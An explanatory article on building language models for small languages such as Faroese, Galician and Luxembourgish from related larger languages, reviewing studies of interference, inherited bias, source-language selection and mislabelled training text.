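# Inherited bias and language errors in low-resource models built from related languages

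## How a model is built from a related language, and what can carry over

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next in a text. Its ability in a language depends on the text its developers train it on, and it needs far more text than most languages have on the web. Developers therefore often build a model for a small language from one that already handles a larger related language, such as Icelandic for Faroese, Spanish for Galician, or Brazilian Portuguese for European Portuguese. The *target language* is the one the new model should serve, and the *source language* is the larger one. A source that shares a recent ancestor with the target is a *sister language*. Close standard varieties of one language, such as Brazilian and European Portuguese, also count as sisters.

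Building a model from a related language (the source language) takes much less data, but the new model can keep the source language's words and grammar where the target language has its own. It can also keep prejudices from the source-language text and the outlook of the country that produced most of it. *Positive transfer* is improvement in the target language that comes from source-language training. *Interference* refers to errors and unnatural choices caused by that training, and *inherited bias* is a social or political slant caused by it.

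### Why the target's own text falls short

Faroese has about 70,000 speakers. For *Family Matters*, Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025) had 95 million words of Faroese, which is all that FineWeb-2, a large public collection of web text, holds after duplicates are removed. The same collection holds 27 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Danish and 1.6 billion of Icelandic. Such gaps between related languages are common. *XDoGE* (2025), a study of how to balance languages in training, lists 78 times as much Portuguese as Galician from FineWeb-2. For the Uralic family, Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gathered 2.8 gigabytes of Estonian and under 7 megabytes of Komi in *Targeted Multilingual Adaptation for Low-resource Language Families*.

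How much text a model needs depends on what it should do. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needed between 660 billion and a trillion or more tokens of training text before its scores on harder tests, such as exam questions, became meaningful. The Faroese total is thousands of times smaller. Repeating the text helps only to a limited extent. Kunz and colleagues trained on theirs five times over, which still comes to under half a billion words. Learning basic grammar takes much less text than learning to answer exam questions, so a model trained on Faroese alone would still be of some use. But its training text would contain many inflected forms only a few times or never, and it would learn few facts.

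Luxembourgish has an unusually large web presence for its 400,000 or so speakers. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* that even such languages usually have too little data of their own to support a strong system. They add that transfer from larger languages also works poorly without enough good text in the target language.

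### The usual recipe

Most projects go through four steps. The Galician Carballo models are a convenient example of the first three, because *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) describes each choice.

The Galician models started from two existing models of about 1.3 billion parameters, which a Catalan project had already adapted to Catalan, Spanish and English. A model that starts from random numbers instead has to learn everything from the scarce Galician text.

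Next, the Galician team replaced the *tokeniser*, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads and writes. A tokeniser made for other languages tends to split the target language's words into many short fragments, so the team trained a new one, with 50,257 pieces, on Galician text. The model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each piece. The team kept the embeddings of pieces that were already in the old vocabulary and gave every new piece the average of all the old embeddings. A piece spelled the same in Spanish and Galician therefore starts with the embedding it had before any Galician training. That helps when the word means the same in both languages but misleads when it doesn't, as with *polo*, which means "pole" in Spanish and "by the" in Galician. Not everyone replaces the tokeniser, but Downey and colleagues found that a vocabulary of about 16,000 pieces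 made for the Uralic languages did better than a general one of 250,000.

The next step is *continued pre-training*, which resumes ordinary training on plain text in the target language. The model guesses each next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights when the guess is off. The Carballo models were trained this way on a corpus of 2.1 billion words. Results vary. *Tucano 2 Cool* cites Portuguese projects that gained a lot from this step and others that gained little or got worse on some tasks. One reason is that a model can lose earlier abilities as it trains on new text. Rodríguez, Paniagua Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Pretraining and Interpretability-Based Evaluation for Low-Resource Languages*, trained Meta's multilingual Llama-3.1-8B further on Galician and related languages. The model's Galician improved, but it lost much of its ability to carry out tasks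 unless the training text also contained varied instructions with answers. Adding translation exercises alone helped only with translation.

The last step is *fine-tuning* on instructions. Before this step, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers train it on thousands of requests paired with good answers. The Slovene project in *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) does this in two rounds, first on a broad mix of tasks and then on chat. Small languages rarely have such examples, so developers translate them by machine or have another model write them, which can introduce more patterns from the source language.

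The order of the steps is not fixed either. For Basque, which has no living relatives, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that adapting an English model that already followed instructions worked best, though Basque text was still essential. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) describes a shortcut in which developers train a base model on the target language, then combine its weights with those of a model that already follows instructions.

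### From parent and child models to Galician

The idea goes back to machine translation. In *Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2016), Zoph, Yuret and colleagues trained a "parent" model to translate French into English, using a corpus with 300 million English tokens. They then started "child" models from the parent's weights and trained them to translate Hausa, Turkish, Uzbek or Urdu into English, with at most 1.8 million tokens each. This raised the child models' scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, by an average of 5.6 points.

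None of those four languages is close to French, so the team ran a side test with Spanish as the child and only 2.5 million words of training data. The Spanish model scored 16.4 with no parent, 29.8 with a German parent and 31.0 with a French one. Nearly all of the gain came from having a well-trained parent, and the kinship of French and Spanish added little more than a point. Later work supports this. According to *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021), Kocmi and Bojar showed in 2018 that a strong parent matters most and that an unrelated one can work. However, these child models wrote only English, so Zoph and colleagues could not have seen French words or grammar in the output.

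de Vries, Bartelds and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Monolingual Models*, kept much more of the source language, and on purpose. They worked on West Frisian and on Gronings, a Low Saxon variety of the northern Netherlands, with models of the BERT type, which analyse text and do not write it. They trained the inner layers to label parts of speech in Dutch, German or English. Separately, they retrained only the word layer, the part that holds the embeddings, on plain text in the target language. Then they put the two together. This is *zero-shot transfer*: the model labels Gronings without having seen a single labelled Gronings sentence. Built from Dutch, it got 91.7% of the labels right, against 85.5% from German and 61.6% from English. Ten megabytes of Gronings text did almost as well as all 43.

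The inner layers of such a model are still those trained on Dutch. This is mostly an advantage for telling nouns from verbs in a language so similar to Dutch, but it is a risk when the model writes text. *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a Dutch model, warns that the method can leave errors of syntax and vocabulary when the source and target languages differ a lot.

Several models have since been built for Galician. It shares a medieval ancestor with Portuguese, but its modern spelling follows Spanish and it has borrowed many Spanish words, so developers can draw on both of these larger languages. In *Conversations in Galician*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) made the first of these models, Cabuxa-7B, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on instructions machine-translated into Galician. They followed a Portuguese project's method and say their work explores how Portuguese can help. But they started from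 the ordinary LLaMA, which was trained mostly on English, and they report no test of Cabuxa-7B's Galician and no comparison that would isolate the help from Portuguese.

The two Carballo models followed in 2024, and then a related model named Carvalho. Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues describe Carvalho in *A Galician-Portuguese Generative Model*. They trained it on more than 6 billion words, split between Galician and European Portuguese, and tested several models on supplying the last word of short texts. Carvalho got 39.7% right in Galician. GlorIA, a model trained only on European Portuguese, got 48.8% in Portuguese but less than half that, 21.9%, in Galician, the language closest to Portuguese. The Galician test was a nearly word-for-word machine translation of the Portuguese one, which if anything should have made it easier for GlorIA.

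### What can carry over

The most obvious inherited fault is using a word from the related language. A Gronings model makes this error if it writes *meisje*, the Dutch word for "girl", instead of the Gronings *wicht*.

Wrong word forms are harder to spot. Danish uses *er* for every person of "to be", as in *jeg er* and *vi er*, while Faroese uses *eg eri* for "I am" and *vit eru* for "we are". A model that writes *vit er* has followed the Danish pattern, and a word list won't catch the error because *er* is also correct Faroese in *hann er*, "he is".

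A sentence can have the wrong structure even if every word and form in it is right. A speaker in Lisbon says *Chamo-me Ana* for "my name is Ana", while a Brazilian will often say *Me chamo Ana*. A model for European Portuguese that puts the pronoun first sounds Brazilian.

Those errors are all interference, whereas inherited bias can appear in sentences with no language errors. One form is social prejudice, such as assuming a nurse is a woman because nurses in the source-language text were mostly women. The other is national viewpoint, where the model treats the source country as the default. For example, someone in Porto asks about "the president" and gets an answer about Brazil. The inherited viewpoint can also be political, as with a Taiwanese chatbot that answered from a mainland Chinese standpoint.

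People do not always agree on what counts as a fault. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Underrepresented Varieties* (Rodríguez, Gamallo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Royal Galician Academy treats Galician as a separate language, while the reintegrationist movement considers it a form of Portuguese and wants its spelling to match. A Portuguese spelling in Galician output is therefore an error by the Academy's standard but may be an improvement by the reintegration

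 standard.

### What "inherited" requires

Calling a fault inherited is a claim about its cause, which the faulty output alone cannot support. If a Faroese model built from Danish wrongly writes *vit er*, Danish may be responsible. But *er* is also a very common word in Faroese, and a model that has seen too few plural subjects may default to it even without any Danish in its training. Distinguishing between these causes requires a *control model* that differs only in its source language.

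In an invented example, a team makes two copies of one small English model. It trains the first on a billion tokens of Danish and the second on a billion more tokens of English. It then trains both on the same Faroese text for the same number of steps. Each model then completes 1,000 sentences that need *eru* after *vit*.

| Extra training before Faroese | Correct *eru* | Wrong: *er* | Wrong: another form |
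|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| English (control) | 880 | 30 | 90 |

Danish accounts for about 60 of the 90 cases of *er* in the first row, since the control model produces 30 with no Danish at all. But the Danish-trained model also makes 80 fewer mistakes of other kinds, so its total is lower, at 100 errors against 120. A team that looked only at the total would see positive transfer and miss the interference. Chance in training can also shift such counts, so a careful team repeats its runs, as Kunz and colleagues did when they compared Scandinavian sources with an English-only start.

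The Galician work mostly does not meet this standard. For the first Carballo study, six linguists checked two models' continuations of 60 texts and found errors of form in 41% of one model's continuations and 22% of the other's. The worse model descends from a multilingual system and the better one from an English-only system. This doesn't show that English is the better starting point, because both models had gone through Catalan, Spanish and English before Galician, and their ancestors differ in much more than language. Gamallo and colleagues suspect that the quality of the ancestors' training text explains the gap. The linguists also found errors of form, mostly in punctuation, in 27% of the original human texts, and the models reproduced them, so errors can also come from the target-language text itself.

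The 2025 comparison of Galician and Portuguese training has a similar gap. Rodríguez and colleagues found that a model trained on both varieties outperformed one trained mainly on Galician, even in Galician, and they credit the mixture. But the better model was also trained on 72.2 million tokens of instructions, compared with 28.5 million for the other. Portuguese may well have helped, but we can't tell from this result by how much. The other 2025 study included a better-matched pair of models. Both were trained on high-quality Galician text and no instructions, but one had a much larger share of Portuguese. Rodríguez and colleagues did not have their human judges evaluate either model.

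### Why a sister is a different kind of source

Much of the published evidence on inherited faults comes from models that started from English or from a mixture of many languages. One difference when a model starts from a sister language is that more of what it has learned stays useful. Where the two languages share a root, an ending or a word order, the pattern learned from the source language is also correct in the target language.

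A related language helps only if the model can use the similarity. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) added several languages to Llama 3.1. Galician gave the best balance between learning the new language and keeping the old ones, and the paper hypothesizes that this is because the model already knew Spanish and Portuguese. Urdu did worst, even though it is very close to Hindi, which Llama 3.1 also supports. A likely reason is that Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, so the model receives the same word as different tokens.

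The second difference is that errors from a sister language are harder to notice. Anyone would spot an English word in a Gronings sentence, but readers may miss a Dutch word such as *meisje*, especially if they use Dutch every day. Software that checks whether a text is in the right language may miss it too. Philippy and colleagues report that models often confuse Luxembourgish with German. Nearly all Luxembourgish speakers also read German, French or English.

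## Choosing the source language

Which language is closest to Faroese depends on the features one compares. Its vocabulary and word endings are nearest to Icelandic, but its sentence structure is closer to that of Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. In "that he isn't coming", Faroese usually puts the negation before the verb (*at hann ikki kemur*), as Danish does (*at han ikke kommer*), while Icelandic puts it after the verb (*að hann kemur ekki*). Faroese verbs change to fit the subject, as Icelandic verbs do and Danish verbs do not, but the Faroese and Icelandic forms can differ. For example, "we are" is *vit eru* in Faroese and *við erum* in Icelandic.

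Each candidate source language would give a Faroese model some useful patterns and some wrong ones. Kunz and colleagues tried Danish, Icelandic, Swedish, and the two written standards of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk.

### Measuring how close the candidates are

They first measured how closely each language resembles Faroese. For vocabulary, they compared the spelling of Faroese dictionary words with their equivalents in each language. For syntax, they took the same sentences in all the languages, replaced every word with its part of speech, and compared the resulting sequences. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

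| Source | Vocabulary | Syntax | Text used in training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.321 | 0.803 | 1.6 billion |
| Nynorsk | 0.205 | 0.790 | 495 million |
| Swedish | 0.181 | 0.794 | 4 billion |
| Bokmål | 0.180 | 0.812 | 4 billion |
| Danish | 0.167 | 0.814 | 4 billion |

Icelandic is well ahead on vocabulary. On syntax, all five languages are within 0.024 of each other, and Danish leads Icelandic by only 0.011, so the syntax score barely distinguishes them. The score also doesn't account for endings, so the correct *vit eru* and the Danish-style *vit er* both count as a pronoun followed by a verb.

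The team then trained two small English models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, separately on each source. They capped the three largest sources at 4 billion tokens. They next trained each resulting model on Faroese text alone, in three runs with different random seeds. They kept the two stages apart because a model that trains on a mixture may also mix languages when it writes. A comparison model went straight from English to Faroese.

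The experiments used two training methods. Full training adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, which takes less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones.

### What the Faroese tests found

To test grammar, the team assembled FoBLiMP, a set of about 4,100 *minimal pairs*. Each pair has two sentences that differ in one feature, and only one of them is correct or natural. A model passes if it gives the better sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The pairs cover subject-verb agreement, verb placement, swapped words, missing words, and better and worse machine translations. A second set, FoBCoMP, uses the same format to test comprehension, with pairs of right and wrong answers about a text's mood, topic or content.

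The team also measured *perplexity*, or how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). The results below are for the 360M model with full training. The joint and merged models in the last two rows use all five sources.

| Training before Faroese | Agreement (%) | FoBLiMP average (%) | FoBCoMP average (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 96.26 | 89.18 | 66.29 | 4.20 |
| Danish | 95.26 | 90.23 | 74.32 | 3.74 |
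| Icelandic | 97.70 | 91.49 | 73.32 | 3.69 |
| Bokmål | 96.70 | 90.26 | 72.20 | 3.89 |
| Nynorsk | 96.12 | 90.13 | 70.26 | 3.91 |
| Swedish | 95.98 | 90.65 | 70.53 | 3.74 |
| All five, trained jointly | 93.97 | 89.52 | 72.74 | 4.01 |
| All five, merged with extra weight on Icelandic | 96.41 | 90.87 | 76.64 | 3.63 |

The agreement column is the most relevant to inherited grammar, because Icelandic has subject-verb agreement and the mainland languages don't. But the test has only 232 pairs, so one percentage point is a little over two pairs. On average, the English-only model got about 9 pairs wrong, the Danish-trained model 11 and the Icelandic-trained model 5. The jointly trained model, which saw mostly mainland text, got 14 wrong.

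That order is what we would expect from the languages' grammar. But if we treat the pairs as a random sample of Faroese sentences, each score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.6 points. The one-point drop from English to Danish could easily be chance, and the 2.4-point gap between Danish and Icelandic is suggestive at best.

Results from the other set-ups are inconclusive. In the 135M model with full training, Danish scored slightly higher than English (95.26% against 95.11%). In the 360M model with LoRA, English, Danish and Icelandic all scored 97.99%. Bokmål, like Danish, has no agreement, yet it beat English in the table above. So there is modest evidence that Icelandic helps with agreement and very little that Danish harms it. The test also can't show which form a model would choose when writing freely.

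The case for Icelandic is stronger across all the grammar tests. Five kinds of pair, two model sizes and two training methods gave 20 comparisons. Icelandic was the best single source in 9 of them and beat the English-only model in 17. But Swedish had the highest average for both 135M models, so kinship isn't the only factor. Nynorsk is second closest in vocabulary but had the lowest average in all four set-ups. It had about an eighth as much text as Bokmål, and Kunz and colleagues suspect that larger, more varied corpora make up for greater distance.

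The ranking was less clear for comprehension. Danish was the best single source in 7 of 20 comparisons, against 5 each for Icelandic and Nynorsk. Four of Nynorsk's wins are weak evidence because they came from the 135M models on two tests of mood with fewer than 100 items each.

A better test has 2,000 questions, each with a wrong answer that GPT-4 picked from the same text. With full training, the 360M model scored 51.8% from English alone, hardly better than guessing, but 65.1% via Danish and 63.2% via Icelandic. With LoRA, it scored 72.8% via Icelandic and 70.4% via Danish. On this test, using a Scandinavian source language mattered much more than which one was used.

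Part of that gain may come from more training of any kind rather than from kinship, because the English-only model had no extra training in place of the Scandinavian stage. The Danish and Icelandic models can be compared more directly, but Danish had two and a half times as much text. For translation from English into Faroese, Swedish was usually the best single source, and the team suggests that its similarity to English may have helped.

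### Using several relatives at once

If Icelandic is better for word endings and Danish for some other things, a developer may want to use both. The obvious way is to train one model on all the sources together. Kunz and colleagues compared this with merging, which combines separately trained models.

Merging starts with copies of the same English model, each trained on one source language. For each copy, the developer subtracts the original weights to see what the training changed. TIES, the merging method used here, keeps only part of each set of changes, in this case half. Where training changed a weight in opposite directions in different copies, TIES keeps the changes in the dominant direction and drops the others. It then adds the remaining changes to the English model in proportions the developer chooses. The developer still has to train the merged model on Faroese.

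With full training, merging worked better than joint training. All three merges tested had lower perplexity than any single source. The best merge for the 360M model reached 76.6% on comprehension, compared with 74.3% for Danish, the best single source. But Icelandic alone was slightly ahead on grammar.

With LoRA, the result was the opposite. The jointly trained models had the lowest perplexity, and the merged models did worse than every single-source model except the Nynorsk one. The languages are the same in both cases, so the cause is probably how the LoRA changes combine.

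The proportions of the source languages in a merge made little difference to perplexity under full training. A merge that favoured Icelandic scored 3.63, an equal merge scored 3.65, and a merge of only Danish and Icelandic scored 3.64. Developers therefore don't need to find the perfect mixture, at least for perplexity.

### What the linguists saw

Two native Faroese linguists rated text from four versions of the 360M model. Two versions were built from Icelandic and two from the merge that favoured Icelandic, and each pair had one version with full training and one with LoRA. None of the four was built from Danish or English alone, so the ratings can't show which source language leads to which errors.

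In the first task, the models continued 100 unfinished sentences from academic papers and local news. Their overall ratings ranged from 3.36 to 3.44 out of 5. These are too close to show which model was best, especially since the two linguists' scores correlated only moderately (0.55). Ratings were near 4 for vocabulary and near 3 for meaning. The models mostly wrote real Faroese words, but the passages often made little sense.

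The second task was to summarise texts. The models couldn't do this without fine-tuning, so Kunz and colleagues trained them on 151 texts with summaries by Claude Sonnet 4. The fully trained Icelandic model scored 4.11 for language quality and the fully trained merge scored 3.82. The LoRA models scored about 2, though the researchers warn that the LoRA settings may have been poor.

Many of the summaries switched between languages. One started in Faroese, moved into something like Danish or Norwegian, then something like Icelandic, and ended in Faroese again. The sentence continuations did not have this problem. Kunz and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on so few examples interfered with the models' language abilities. A developer who checks only sentence continuations could therefore choose a source language, fine-tune the model, and find that it now mixes languages.

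### Northern Sámi and Upper Sorbian

The same team repeated the experiment with 360M models for two smaller languages, where they could compare related source languages with those that speakers also use. Northern Sámi belongs to the Uralic family, like Finnish and Estonian, but most of its speakers also use a majority language such as Norwegian or Swedish. Upper Sorbian is a Slavic language of eastern Germany, related to Czech and Polish, and all its speakers know German.

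For Northern Sámi, related languages were better sources than neighbouring Scandinavian ones. On 2,536 grammar pairs from the same collection as the Faroese agreement test, the model with LoRA scored 87.2% via Finnish and 86.0% via Estonian, compared with 83.6% via Swedish, 83.2% via Bokmål and 81.1% with English alone. Finnish led Bokmål by about 100 pairs, which is much firmer evidence than the handful of pairs in Faroese.

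For Upper Sorbian, full training via Czech gave 80.1% and via Polish 75.3%. Training via German gave 72.6%, slightly below the 73.7% from English alone. That test has only 186 pairs, but perplexity was also better via Czech and Polish than via German.

Choosing a source language was easier for Northern Sámi than for Faroese, because the closest relatives of Northern Sámi also had plenty of text. As with Faroese, better grammar didn't reliably bring better comprehension. Northern Sámi comprehension scores hardly changed with the source language.

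### Where kinship helps less

Creole languages are a harder case. Many arose in colonial plantation settlements, where people had no language in common, and they draw on several ancestor languages. Lent, Bugliarello and Søgaard (2022), in *Ancestor-to-Creole Transfer is Not a Walk in the Park*, tested whether those ancestors make good source languages. For Haitian Creole, they trained small models on equal amounts of French, Fon, Spanish and Igbo, then measured how well the models predicted Haitian text, which was not in the training data. They did the same for three other creoles.

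Predictions got worse as training went on. They improved again after much longer training, but so did those of models trained on Afrikaans, Cherokee, Hungarian and Quechua, so the ancestry of the source languages could not explain the improvement. The improvement also had no practical use. For Nigerian Pidgin, later versions of the model were worse than earlier ones at finding names in text. In contrast, training on related languages helped slightly at first for Spanish and Danish, the comparison languages.

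This experiment is weak evidence against French as a source for Haitian Creole today. The models were tiny and learned only from Bible translations. French, which supplied most of Haitian Creole's vocabulary, made up just a quarter of the text. Afrikaans is also an odd choice of unrelated language for the creoles with English ancestry, since it is fairly closely related to English. Above all, the models were never trained further on the creole itself, the stage at which the Faroese models made most of their progress. The experiment does show that having an ancestor in the training text is not enough by itself.

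Arabic shows how much can depend on the task. News and formal writing use Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak and often post online in dialects that differ widely from it. Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026) compared models trained on the standard variety, on a single dialect, and on mixtures in *From FusHa to Folk*. All were BERT-type models, so none generated text. The team left the models unchanged and trained simple classifiers on their internal representations.

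The standard model did fairly well at labeling parts of speech and finding names in dialect text, but it was weaker at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Khalak and colleagues suggest that the dialects share much of their syntax with the standard and often use standard forms for names, whereas opinions depend on local idioms and ways of negating.

The amount of dialect text in a model's training data also mattered. DziriBERT, trained on 20 million tokens of Algerian Arabic, often beat the general models on Algerian. The standard model was trained on 12.6 billion tokens. But dialect models trained on 3 or 4 million tokens, such as those for Lebanese and Jordanian, did worse than the general ones.

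A model trained on many dialects also performed worse than the best single-dialect models, even though it had more text. The team infers that the dialects interfere with each other. That may be right, but the models also differed in their vocabularies and training settings, so the comparison isn't controlled.

An older study of Turkic languages lets us separate the contribution of a related language from that of text in the target language. In *Kardeş-NLU*, Şenel, Ebing and colleagues (2024) used Turkish to help with Azerbaijani, Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Uyghur and Uzbek. They started from XLM-R, a multilingual model, and added Turkish both in further training on Wikipedia and in the task examples, which they machine-translated from English.

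On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. Further training on the target language alone, with English examples, raised it to 71.0%, so Turkish added about 2 of the 6.6 points. Uyghur gained the most, rising from 42.2% to 59.4%, but further training on Uyghur text accounted for 14.5 of those 17.2 points. Turkish helped very little on a test of sentence similarity.

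Azerbaijani, which belongs to the same branch as Turkish, showed the clearest benefit from a close relative. Using Turkish task examples instead of English ones raised its score from 76.5% to 80.1% without further training on plain text. Şenel and colleagues did not test an unrelated language in place of Turkish, so even here it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the two languages being related.

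### Ranking sources in advance

Training a model from every candidate language is expensive, so several teams have looked for ways to predict which will work. Most of these methods predict the effect on a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. These researchers use "interference" to mean that a second language makes the loss worse, not that Danish words turn up in Faroese sentences. A source language that scores well on loss could therefore still introduce its own words into the model's output.

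One large set of scores comes from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They compared models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. The single-language model trains on 42 billion tokens. If the bilingual model needs twice as many to reach the same loss, the second language has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is zero. In general,

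score = (2 × 42 billion − tokens the bilingual model needs) ÷ 42 billion.

A bilingual model that needs only 63 billion tokens scores 0.5. Half of its text is in the target language, so it has used 31.5 billion target-language tokens, compared with 42 billion for the single-language model.

Longpre and colleagues found that English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese also helped each other. Sharing a script made a large difference and sharing a family a smaller one. Outside close pairs, the benefit often went only one way. The study measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. It also worked at a scale of 42 billion tokens, which no developer has for Faroese.

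Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained models on every pairing of 83 languages, with a million sentences per language. For languages A and B, their score is

(loss on A when trained alone − loss on A when trained with B) ÷ loss on A when trained alone.

If the loss on A goes from 2.0 to 2.2 when B is added to the training data, the score is −0.1. Nearly every score was negative. Only Bosnian gained, slightly, from Croatian. As in ATLAS, the effect of A on B could differ from that of B on A. Languages with the same script harmed each other less, but sharing a family made no clear difference.

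These models were very small, with two layers, and didn't generate text. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on two languages presumably saw less of each, which would lower the scores for any pairing. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing partner languages than for deciding whether to use one.

Alastruey and colleagues checked this with 24-layer models of Greek, Burmese and Dutch, and partners with worse scores did reduce accuracy more. On a task of recognising what a user wants, Greek accuracy fell from 45.8% to an average of 42.7% with the better partners and 40.2% with the worse ones. None of the partners in these checks was a close relative.

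Predicting such scores from descriptions of the languages takes less computation than measuring them. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model to predict the ATLAS scores for 24 languages from 387 features in linguistic databases, such as whether verbs agree with their subjects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.705 with the real scores when one language of a pair was missing from the training data, but only about 0.41 when both were.

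Plain similarity between languages was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.04. A model that used script, family, region and the size of each language's Wikipedia reached 0.62. The team had too few languages to establish that the grammatical features did better than this model.

Harmsen and colleagues also asked why English ranks so high. It came first in the raw scores, but Marathi and Filipino led once they adjusted for script, distance and amount of text. They treat this as a diagnosis, not as advice to train on Marathi, because the adjusted order is unstable. Still, the result means that a ranking can favour a language because it has abundant data. That is a good reason to choose a source language for a model being built now, but anyone deciding which language to collect more text in needs the adjusted comparison.

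The method isn't available for many small languages. Kunz and colleagues note that Faroese is missing from the major databases of this kind. A sparse entry may be no better than a missing one. When Harmsen and colleagues added Central Kurdish, which had 8% of its features filled in in one database, the correlation for unseen languages fell from 0.51 to about zero.

Another shortcut, choosing the source model that best predicts Faroese text before any Faroese training, can reject a good source. In the 360M model with LoRA, Swedish had a higher perplexity than English alone at that stage (61.4 against 58.3), so a developer using this test would have ruled it out. After Faroese training, Swedish tied with Danish for the best single-source result, at 3.19.

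### A selection procedure

Since no ranking replaces a trial, the practical course is to narrow the field cheaply and then train small models.

1. Decide what the model will do, and ask native speakers where each candidate's grammar differs from the target's. For Faroese the list would include verb agreement for Danish and the position of the negation for Icelandic.

2. Shortlist the closest relative and a relative with more text, preferably in the target's script. Be wary of a source with little text, as Nynorsk had. Keep English as a control even if nobody intends to use it.

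3. Train a small model from each source, with the same amount of source text, then the same target text. Give the control an equal amount of extra English, which the Faroese study did not do. Repeat each run at least three times. If one source has far more text available, add a run that uses all of it, because that is what the final model would get.

4. Compare the models only after the target-language training, and test each grammatical difference on the list separately. With scores near 96%, it takes about 3,000 pairs to bring the standard error of a difference between two models down to half a point. With 232 pairs, ignore gaps of a point or two.

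5. Fine-tune the leading models for their intended task and have native speakers read what they write. Ask the readers to mark every foreign word or construction and the language it seems to come from.

6. If two sources are good at different things, try combining them. The Faroese results favour merging after full training and joint training with LoRA. Then repeat steps 4 and 5, since a combination can also bring in errors from both.

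7. If the results are still close, choose the source whose errors readers and language-checking software can catch most easily, which would count against German for Luxembourgish. Test social and political bias separately before settling on it, because none of these comparisons measured either.

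## Checking that the training text is in the target language

After choosing a source language, a developer needs text in the target language. Most of it will come from public collections that software has gathered from the web and sorted by language, and the sorting is often wrong. Text labelled as the target language may be in a larger related language. If German text is mislabelled as Luxembourgish, for example, the model learns more German at the stage meant to teach it Luxembourgish. If it later writes German words, the developer can't tell whether they came from the source model or from the mislabelled text.

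### Luxembourgish text that isn't Luxembourgish

Philippy and colleagues checked the four largest collections of paired English and Luxembourgish sentences in OPUS, a public library of translated text. They ran an automatic language identifier, OpenLID-v3, on the Luxembourgish half of each pair, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. For the two biggest collections, NLLB and CCMatrix, they used samples of 100,000 pairs.

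| Collection | Origin of the text | Share not in Luxembourgish |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | Wikipedia | 0.77% |
| NLLB | Web pages | 21.39% |
| KDE4 | Software messages | 70.05% |
| CCMatrix | Web pages | 99.42% |

These figures are automatic estimates. The team found the identifier reliable for Luxembourgish in early trials but doesn't report having speakers check the results. The KDE4 figure is the least certain, because software messages are often only a few words long and identifiers do worst on short text. Such errors can't explain the CCMatrix figure, since the same tool accepted nearly everything in WikiMatrix. The figures don't show how much of the rejected text was German.

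Luxembourgish should be an easy case. It is an official language with state-backed spelling rules and a free online dictionary. It uses the Latin script, is close to German, and has many French loanwords. It also has more Wikipedia articles than Yoruba or Igbo, which have at least 50 times as many speakers.

Collecting text depends on tools that developers mostly built for larger languages. The models that match sentences across languages are weaker in Luxembourgish, and its web text is noisier. Many standard tests leave the language out, so faults go unnoticed. Its first treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up, has only 20 sentences. Luxembourgish is also harder to tell apart from German because the two languages are so similar.

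### How often identifiers confuse relatives

Most of the language identifiers used to build the largest web collections turn the words and letter sequences of a text into numbers, add these up, and pick the language that best fits the total. Related languages share many words and letter sequences, so their totals can be very similar.

An identifier also can't label text as a language that is missing from its list. The earlier OpenLID-v2 covered Serbian only in Cyrillic, although Serbs also write it in Latin script, so it labelled Serbian in Latin script as Bosnian or Croatian. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues report in *OpenLID-v3* (2026) that half of the "Bosnian" text in HPLT 3.0, one of the two largest multilingual web collections, was Serbian.

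The new version adds Latin-script Serbian and was tested on several groups of related languages. In the table below, precision is the share of text labeled as a language that is actually in that language. Recall is the share of text in a language that gets the correct label.

| Test text | Language | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary debates | Bosnian | 11.6 | 47.7 |
| | Croatian | 87.5 | 79.2 |
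| | Serbian (Latin script) | 95.0 | 53.8 |
| Mixed Scandinavian sentences | Danish | 81.8 | 83.8 |
| | Norwegian Bokmål | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| | Norwegian Nynorsk | 89.7 | 84.6 |
| | Swedish | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| Languages of Italy | Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian | 96.5 | 74.2 |

The identifier performed worst on Bosnian. It found 73 of the 153 Bosnian sentences among the 2,600 from parliament, and it labeled more than 500 Croatian and Serbian sentences as Bosnian. A human reader has good clues, such as the word for "milk", which is *mlijeko* in Bosnian and Croatian but *mleko* in Serbian. The tools still confused Bosnian with Serbian when a text contained other words found in those two languages but not in Croatian.

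For *Multi-label Scandinavian Language Identification (SLIDE)* (2025), Fedorova, Frydenberg and colleagues built the Scandinavian test set used above. They found that about 5% of its sentences were valid in more than one language, as were 16% of those under six words. One Danish sentence would be correct Norwegian Bokmål if a comma were removed. When a sentence is valid in two languages, an identifier that gives only one label must miss the other, which lowers some of the Scandinavian recall figures.

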